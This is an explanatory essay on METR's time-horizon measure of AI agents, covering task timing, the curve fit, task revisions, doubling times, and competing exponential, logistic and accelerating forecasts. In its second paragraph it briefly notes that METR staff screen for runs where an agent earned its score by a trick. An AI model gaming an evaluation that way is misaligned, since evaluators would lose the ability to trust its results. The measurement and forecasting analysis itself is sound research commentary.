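The original measurement used 170 tasks from three sets. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The other seven are the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

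METR paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the result. If a task isn't scored simply as right or wrong, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent earned its score by a trick instead of doing the task. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the size of its group, so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate the result. For example, nine similar tasks together count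 as much as three unrelated ones.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the agent's horizon in place of a player's rating and the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. The logistic curve describes one agent's results on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't imply that progress over time will level off.

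Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

### Reading the curve for GPT-5

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so β, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.57), a reduction of a little over 40%.

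| Length of task for a human expert | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 3% |

An employer might care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one. METR doesn't publish it because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent can complete only 99% of them. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate (doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original data), so METR expects the 99% horizon to show a similar trend.

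A 50% success rate at a given task length can include tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the result much better than one who knows only the time horizon.

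The philosopher Toby Ord explores a simpler explanation for the decline in success in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by its 50% horizon, so it succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as that horizon. Its 80% horizon is then about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so success fell more gradually than a constant risk would imply. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty.

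METR's time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long an agent can work on its own, as the name might suggest. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one.

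### From seven months to 3.6

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and remeasured some of the models. The table gives the old and new values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and GPT-2's value from the original paper. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
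| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) |
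| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trendline to a horizon of 167 hours and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, in which case the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models.

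So far, the faster trend has predicted better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, a doubling every 207 days gives about 3.4 hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the prediction. The slower trend fit six years of data well as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but it underestimated growth over the following year.

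Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar error over a much shorter period. On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast that the longest at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker at those requiring judgement than at coding.

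The fall in doubling time from 207 days to 110 can't all be attributed to faster progress, because METR changed the tasks as well as the models and the period. Forecasts depend heavily on which of METR's published doubling times is used. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, 3.8 doublings later.

| Doubling time | Based on | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
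|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | Spring 2028 |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original tasks | October 2027 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | June 2027 |
| 110 days | November 2026 update | March 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, revised tasks | January 2027 |

All of these dates are earlier than the original central estimate of mid-2029. They differ from each other by more than a year, partly because of the choice of tasks.

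### How the revised tasks changed the trend

In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

With the revised tasks, the estimated time horizon fell by 57% for the later version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. The two models came out 640 days apart. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, which is four doublings, or one every 160 days. On the revised tasks, it was 59 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 109 days. For all models released since 2023, the revised tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

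METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better, and notes that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. The exception is the later GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. But the old intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same as before. The intervals are therefore so wide that estimates staying within them is weak evidence that the choice of tasks hardly matters.

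The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker support for the trend than it seems. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new trend uses their old values. The trend also spans so many doublings that 50% shifts in the time horizons of some later models have little effect on its slope.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests why GPT-4's estimated horizon changed so easily. Using data from 26 models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small change in a model's success rate changes its horizon a lot. GPT-4's two estimates, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are both in that range. The flat stretch also means that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30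 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

METR also replaced the software that runs the agents, and tested five models on the original tasks with both versions. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The two falls reflected statistically significant differences in success rates, but on the revised tasks the two versions gave nearly the same horizons. The published values for o3 now include 78, 94, 110 and 121 minutes, depending on the tasks, the software and the analysis.

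On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. A steeper curve brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that month as 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 2.75. The correction may explain why this ratio is well below the original four to six and close to what a constant risk of failure per minute would give.

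### A ceiling at 16 hours

METR can measure an agent's time horizon only if the agent fails enough tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 software tasks rated above eight hours in the revised set, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures, the data hardly show where the curve drops to 50%.

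The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 110 days per doubling. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks covers 1.7 doublings. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR added longer tasks, the obvious remedy, in November. But timing people on them takes a lot of labor. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take four people a week each, and some attempts would fail. In the rest of the update's title, METR warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

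These difficulties affect the level of the trendline more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues explain that a set of unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so the errors largely move together. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor c, the line keeps its slope, and the date on which it reaches a given length moves by

D × log₂ c

where D is the doubling time. An error by a factor of ten shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is about 23 months at 207 days each but only 12 months at 110. The faster the growth, the less the exact level matters to a forecast.

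*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3. But the errors might differ between short and long tasks. For instance, if METR gave the hard tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

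### Whose time counts

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew their field but not the particular project, and got roughly the same instructions as the AI agent.

People who know a software project work on it much faster than outsiders do. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers, who regularly work on the software, on a small set of real problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Measured in maintainers' time, a two-hour horizon would therefore be between 7 and 24 minutes.

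If the horizon doubles every 110 days, a factor of 5 to 18 delays any given horizon by 8 to 15 months. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This answers the objection about context, if readers keep to it. On this reading, an eight-hour horizon is not a reason to replace an experienced employee with an agent.

Another problem is that the human experts succeeded in only 286 of their 558 recorded attempts (51%) at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If METR fitted the same curve to the humans' results, the humans would also have a limited 50% time horizon, somewhere within the range of the tasks' lengths. An eight-hour task is one that took the successful people about eight hours, so a typical expert might not finish it in a day.

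Discarding failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter. If one person solves a problem in two hours and three others give up after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human experts, which is the point where their fitted success-rate curves cross. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. From this, the post estimates that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

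Such a large difference between the two rates is possible without any change in the data. Let x be the logarithm of task length, a − bx the model's log-odds of success, and A − Bx the humans'. The model's 50% horizon is at x = a/b, while the curves cross at

x = (a − A) / (b − B)

If a better model has a higher a and the same b, each unit increase in a moves its horizon by 1/b and the crossing by 1/(b − B). The crossing moves 3.6 times as fast as the horizon, as it does in the post, if the humans' success falls 72% as steeply as the model's. As with the sprinters, b − B is a small difference between two slopes, so a modest error in the humans' slope would change the crossing's growth rate considerably.

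Even a reliable crossing would need careful interpretation, because METR asked people to work as fast as possible, and some attempts ended because they gave up or ran out of time. A model that succeeds more often than they did on 12-hour tasks has outperformed professionals working alone on unfamiliar problems, under conditions that discouraged persistence. The same people might have succeeded with more time or if they had known the project better.

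### Other domains and longer projects

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In later work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for another kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the November rate and nearly four at the original one. A forecast from METR's main graph could therefore be right for software but years too early for other work, even if both trends have the same slope.

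The time a task takes people is also a less natural measure of difficulty in some fields than in others. Ord notes that some spatial reasoning and intuitive physics problems that people solve in seconds are hard for AI models, while models quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Ord still takes the clear trendline as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

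Even the slope of the trend can depend on who estimates the task times. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. The SWE-bench times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates were especially low compared with the contractors' times for the easiest problems. Weak models solve mainly easy problems, so their horizons came out too short, which made later growth look too fast.

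METR has only partly answered the complaint that its tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports the slope of METR's trendline, at least for the tasks in its collection. METR acknowledges that these tasks are still much cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and results that a program can't score.

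Some critics also ask why METR fits an exponential. METR replies that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date, and that it has seen no slowdown that would justify a logistic curve.

Cotra also suggests that very long tasks may mostly be collections of shorter ones. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month's work between several people, and they almost always break a project of several years into parts. If long projects can mostly be split this way, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

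One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need, instead of how long one person would take. The two measures would be nearly the same for an hour of debugging but could differ greatly for a year of programming, so the same AI progress would have a different doubling time on each.

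## Three curves through the same points: flattening, steady and accelerating growth

METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons. Other forecasters have fitted much the same measurements with logistic curves, which eventually flatten, or with superexponential curves, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Even forecasters who agree on an exponential can disagree widely about the next year, because they may fit it to different past years.

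### Which years to include

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. The table extends each trend for a year.

| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
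| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The longest forecast is nearly five times the shortest. METR's interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 26 to 57 hours. The other two forecasts fall outside that range. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' attempts, but not for the choice of years.

The starting year had mattered much less in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues' paper, originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that growth since 2023 matched growth since 2019 to within 11%.

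Analysts usually drop old data because something has changed. Results from before September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, may describe a process that has ended. But using only recent data can also mislead. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and in 2023 GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range. Later models could cross it quickly, which makes growth since 2023 look faster than it would on tasks of evenly increasing difficulty.

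But this can't fully explain the faster growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy range in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Growing from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months takes one doubling about every 113 days. That estimate rests on only two models, but it is much closer to the recent doubling times than to the one since 2019.

The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the three trendlines were at about 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, higher than all of them, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included all three, so the result didn't show which trendline was right.

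### How errors grow with distance

A general estimate of how far such forecasts miss comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks don't cancel out later. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that the average will continue for τ more years. The expected squared error is then

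K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, as estimated from the past data.

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks and would remain even with unlimited past data. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the average change, which the forecast repeats every year. It exceeds τ once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. The fraction in front accounts for the difficulty of estimating K from a few changes.

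For a forecast five years ahead from five past changes, the formula gives K² × 4/2 × (5 + 25/5), or 20K². The typical error is the square root of that, about 4.5K. With thirty past changes, the formula gives K² × 29/27 × (5 + 25/30), or about 6.3K², and the typical error falls to 2.5K.

| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 30 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5K | 1.1K |
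| 5 | 4.5K | 2.5K |
| 10 | 7.7K | 3.8K |
| 20 | 14.1K | 6.0K |

Farmer and Lafond backtested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead with m set to 5. After they allowed for some persistence in the shocks, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the model predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. This is good evidence for extrapolation in general, but the sample excludes 13 of the original 66 technologies because they had not improved significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

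The formula also shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses by ignoring older AI models. If we divide METR's data into quarters, we get about 8 changes since 2024 and about 27 since 2019. Using the shorter series makes the typical error 30% larger for a forecast one year ahead and 50% larger for three years ahead. That is a modest loss if growth did change in 2024. But the formula assumes a constant average rate, so we can't use it to tell whether the rate changed.

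Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had more erratic costs. Their measure of this volatility, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. Even at the original doubling time of 207 days, METR's time horizon grew faster than the cost of any of the 53 technologies fell. If the same relation held for time horizons, K would be about 0.95, and a one-year forecast from six yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of nearly four. Time horizons may well behave differently from costs, and METR's points have stayed closer to their line than a K of 0.95 would suggest. Still, by this standard a disagreement between 19 and 93 hours isn't surprising.

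### A logistic curve with its turning point in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-known argument that growth may be flattening. In February 2026 they fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that METR had classed as leading at release. The curve's turning point, where it reaches half its limit and growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had said that a logistic fit put the turning point far in the future.

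Ge and colleagues chose the logistic curve that minimised the average squared error in minutes. That error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so it was minimising a different error. The logistic curve also has one more adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in fitting methods makes the comparison unfair, and warn that all the curves were tested on the data used to fit them.

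Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so missing it by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that puts it at zero adds only 0.001. A rough reconstruction of the logistic curve from METR's figures puts GPT-2's horizon at well under a millisecond, which is thousands of times too short but barely worsens the fit. On a logarithmic scale, missing by a factor of two adds the same error for every model.

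Neither choice is always right. Someone who wants to predict next year's horizon in hours has good reason to care most about recent models. But a fit in minutes hardly uses the data from the first four years, so it can't show that the logistic curve describes the whole period since 2019 better than the exponential does.

The curve's limit can be estimated from its height at the turning point, in June 2025. The leading models' horizons were 94 minutes in April (o3) and 109 minutes in July (Grok 4), so the curve was at about 100 minutes in June. Its limit was about twice that, or roughly three and a half hours.

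Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that limit. METR's log shows that the model was added to its list of results on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Its horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, nearly five hours, though the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed with about 12 hours on the revised tasks. Switching to those tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the limit by the same percentage puts it at a little over five hours, around the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the curve first among premature predictions of flattening, ahead of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off.

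Growth rates provide another test, which doesn't depend on the limit. A logistic curve grows at the rate

k × (1 − S/L)

where S is its present value and L is its limit. At the turning point S is half of L, so the growth rate has halved and the doubling time is twice as long as at the start. If the horizon had turned in June 2025, its doubling time should have been getting longer throughout that year. METR's estimates got shorter as it restricted them to later models, and its November 2026 update gave 3.6 months.

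### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which gives a reason why growth might end. It divides a model's horizon into two parts:

h(t) = γ₁ × B(t) × (1 + γ₂ × R(t))

B stands for the basic abilities that a model gets from training on large amounts of text, and R for the ability to reason at length, which is set to zero for models not trained to do so. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When basic abilities level off, reasoning can still be rising steeply, and because the two multiply, the total can look like a single exponential. In a simplified version of this, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one curve after another levels off, and flattens after the last.

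The fitted turning points were November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then fell below it. The model was a fairer test than the simple logistic curve because it predicted a slowdown that nobody could yet have observed. But METR's November update, which Newsroom America summarises, still found exponential improvement on some abilities, and a doubling time of 3.6 months is far from a plateau.

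The curves failed, but Ge and colleagues had not offered them as rigorous forecasts. They said their goal was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their more durable point is that if past growth came from a series of new methods, each of which eventually levelled off, then extending the line means predicting more such methods. The smooth fit would then show only that new methods have arrived often enough to sustain growth so far.

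### The case for a steady exponential

METR has seen no slowdown. It also objects that a forecaster who sees only the left side of a logistic curve can't tell where the curve will level off, as happened with the early FrontierMath scores.

When the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* fitted a logistic curve to data that included Claude Opus 4.6, the curve levelled off at about 17 days, compared with the three and a half hours implied by Ge and colleagues' curve. The newsletter's exponential, logistic and accelerating curves each accounted for 97.5 to 97.8% of the variance in the data they were fitted to, so the fit gave hardly any reason to choose between them.

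If the data can't locate the limit, they also can't show that it is far away, so METR's objection supports less than it seems to. An exponential is a reasonable default because it has fewer parameters and has predicted better so far, but a forecaster should still give some probability to a bend.

Results on other kinds of task offer some support for the exponential. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. So the growth on METR's own tasks was not unusual. But the range is wide, since a horizon grows fourfold in a year if it doubles every six months and 64-fold if it doubles every two.

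Several forecasts that assumed steady growth can now be checked. In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend and predicted that models could work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, several months early. That estimate is very uncertain, however, and it measures how long the tasks take a person rather than how long the model works.

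Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up. If the horizon doubles every 110 days from Opus 4.6 onward, it will be about 95 hours at the end of December, close to Cotra's revised guess from March. Starting from the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, the same growth would give about 42 hours, still above Cotra's original 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

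Cotra had noticed that recent growth might be faster but adjusted only slightly for it. Giving equal weight to METR's three doubling times would have produced a much wider range, with a middle forecast of around 40 hours for the end of the year.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but argues that this is little help in predicting when. The post recommends that forecasters use what they know about the underlying process, as epidemiologists do when they calculate how many people are left to infect. For forecasters who don't understand the process, it recommends assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. It dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it estimates that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends in less than two.

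The 22% follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its present age and T its total duration. The fraction that has already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is less than a + x, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of this is

1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

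With a = 7 and x = 2, it is 2/9, or 22%. When x equals a, it is one half, so seven more years is the median. (The post also calls it the average, but this distribution has no finite average, because very long durations remain too likely.)

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Astral Codex Ten says that time should be measured from the last change in the trend, and METR's shorter doubling times suggest that the trend may have changed around 2024.

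| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Someone who uses the 88.6-day doubling time because growth sped up in 2024 should not also use the 22% figure, which assumes that nothing has changed since 2019. The recent trend seems faster, but it has a shorter track record. A 50% chance of a change is also not a 50% chance of a slowdown, because growth could speed up instead.

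The other assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment, is hard to justify. People tend to analyse a trend once it has become striking, which may be late in the trend. Earlier trends show how the rule can work and fail. In 1986, when Levy had 18 years of chess ratings, the rule would have given the trend a 62% chance of lasting the 11 years until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and it did. For Go in 2014, after eight years of steady improvement, the rule would have given a 20% chance of a break within two years, and AlphaGo broke the trend in that time. In 1983, the gap between men's and women's running records had been narrowing for about six decades, so the rule would have given only a 3% chance that the narrowing would stop within two years, just as it was stopping. A forecaster who knew why women had been catching up could have given a much higher probability.

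### Reasons to expect a shrinking doubling time

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has given several reasons why the doubling time might keep falling. One is that doubling the length of a long task may require fewer new skills than doubling the length of a short one. A model that can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes over a one-month project may already have most of the skills needed for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task might require new ones.

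Another reason to expect accelerating growth is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that surpassed them at everything should have an infinite horizon. If the horizon becomes infinite on some definite date, growth must be faster than exponential before then. But this argument depends on how the horizon is defined. METR defines it by how often a model succeeds, regardless of whether people would do better. If even the best possible worker would fail most ten-year projects, a superhuman AI could still have a finite horizon.

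The third reason is that AI can speed up AI research. Better models then help produce the next models sooner, which can shorten the doubling time even if the first two arguments are wrong.

Suppose the present doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The first n doublings then take

D × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is less than 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only D/(1 − q) days. In the table, D is METR's 110 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so q is 0.9.

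| Doublings | Growth in horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 440 days | 378 days |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1,100 days | 716 days |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 2,200 days | 966 days |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | 1,100 days |

The two forecasts differ by only two months after four doublings, but by more than three years after twenty. The accelerating forecast also depends heavily on q. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 2,200 days, or six years instead of three.

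The blogger titotal and other critics object that METR's data barely support a shrinking doubling time. A difference of two months after four doublings is far too small to detect when the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers 3.6 doublings. METR's comparison of curves in March 2025 also favoured the exponential over the accelerating hyperbola. Growth seems to have sped up since then, but a single change to a shorter, constant doubling time, caused by training models to reason, could explain that equally well. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because the single change has already happened, while a shrinking doubling time would continue to shrink.

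Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have largely agreed about the data and said their reasons for expecting acceleration are mainly conceptual. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it means a graph of horizons can't give the accelerating curve much support. An early version of the curve also rose too fast. A commenter on tdo's post read *AI 2027*'s accelerating line as reaching four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at 50% success that November. Since 80% horizons had been several times shorter than 50% ones, its 80% horizon was probably well below four hours.

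The project's later forecasts underestimated how fast progress would be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even under their most aggressive model.

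They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The update uses several methods:

| What Lifland and colleagues extended | Superhuman AI researcher |
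|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be, because some of the methods share data and assumptions. The first date also becomes later if the model must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well. Every result that relies on the 1.7 is subject to the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which allowed for overall progress between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues said they had written the post quickly, and they couldn't determine why their model had been wrong. The surprise is a reason to doubt the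 model's old forecasts, but one uncertain measurement is a weak basis for new forecasts that are precise to within a few months.

### What knowing the causes adds

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trendlines are the wrong tool for much of the question. Extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, such as those METR measures. Tasks that AI can't yet do at all have no useful trend, so a forecaster has to reason from what they require. For example, a 2016 list of what AI could do didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics, so extending the progress of every item on it would not have predicted those abilities.

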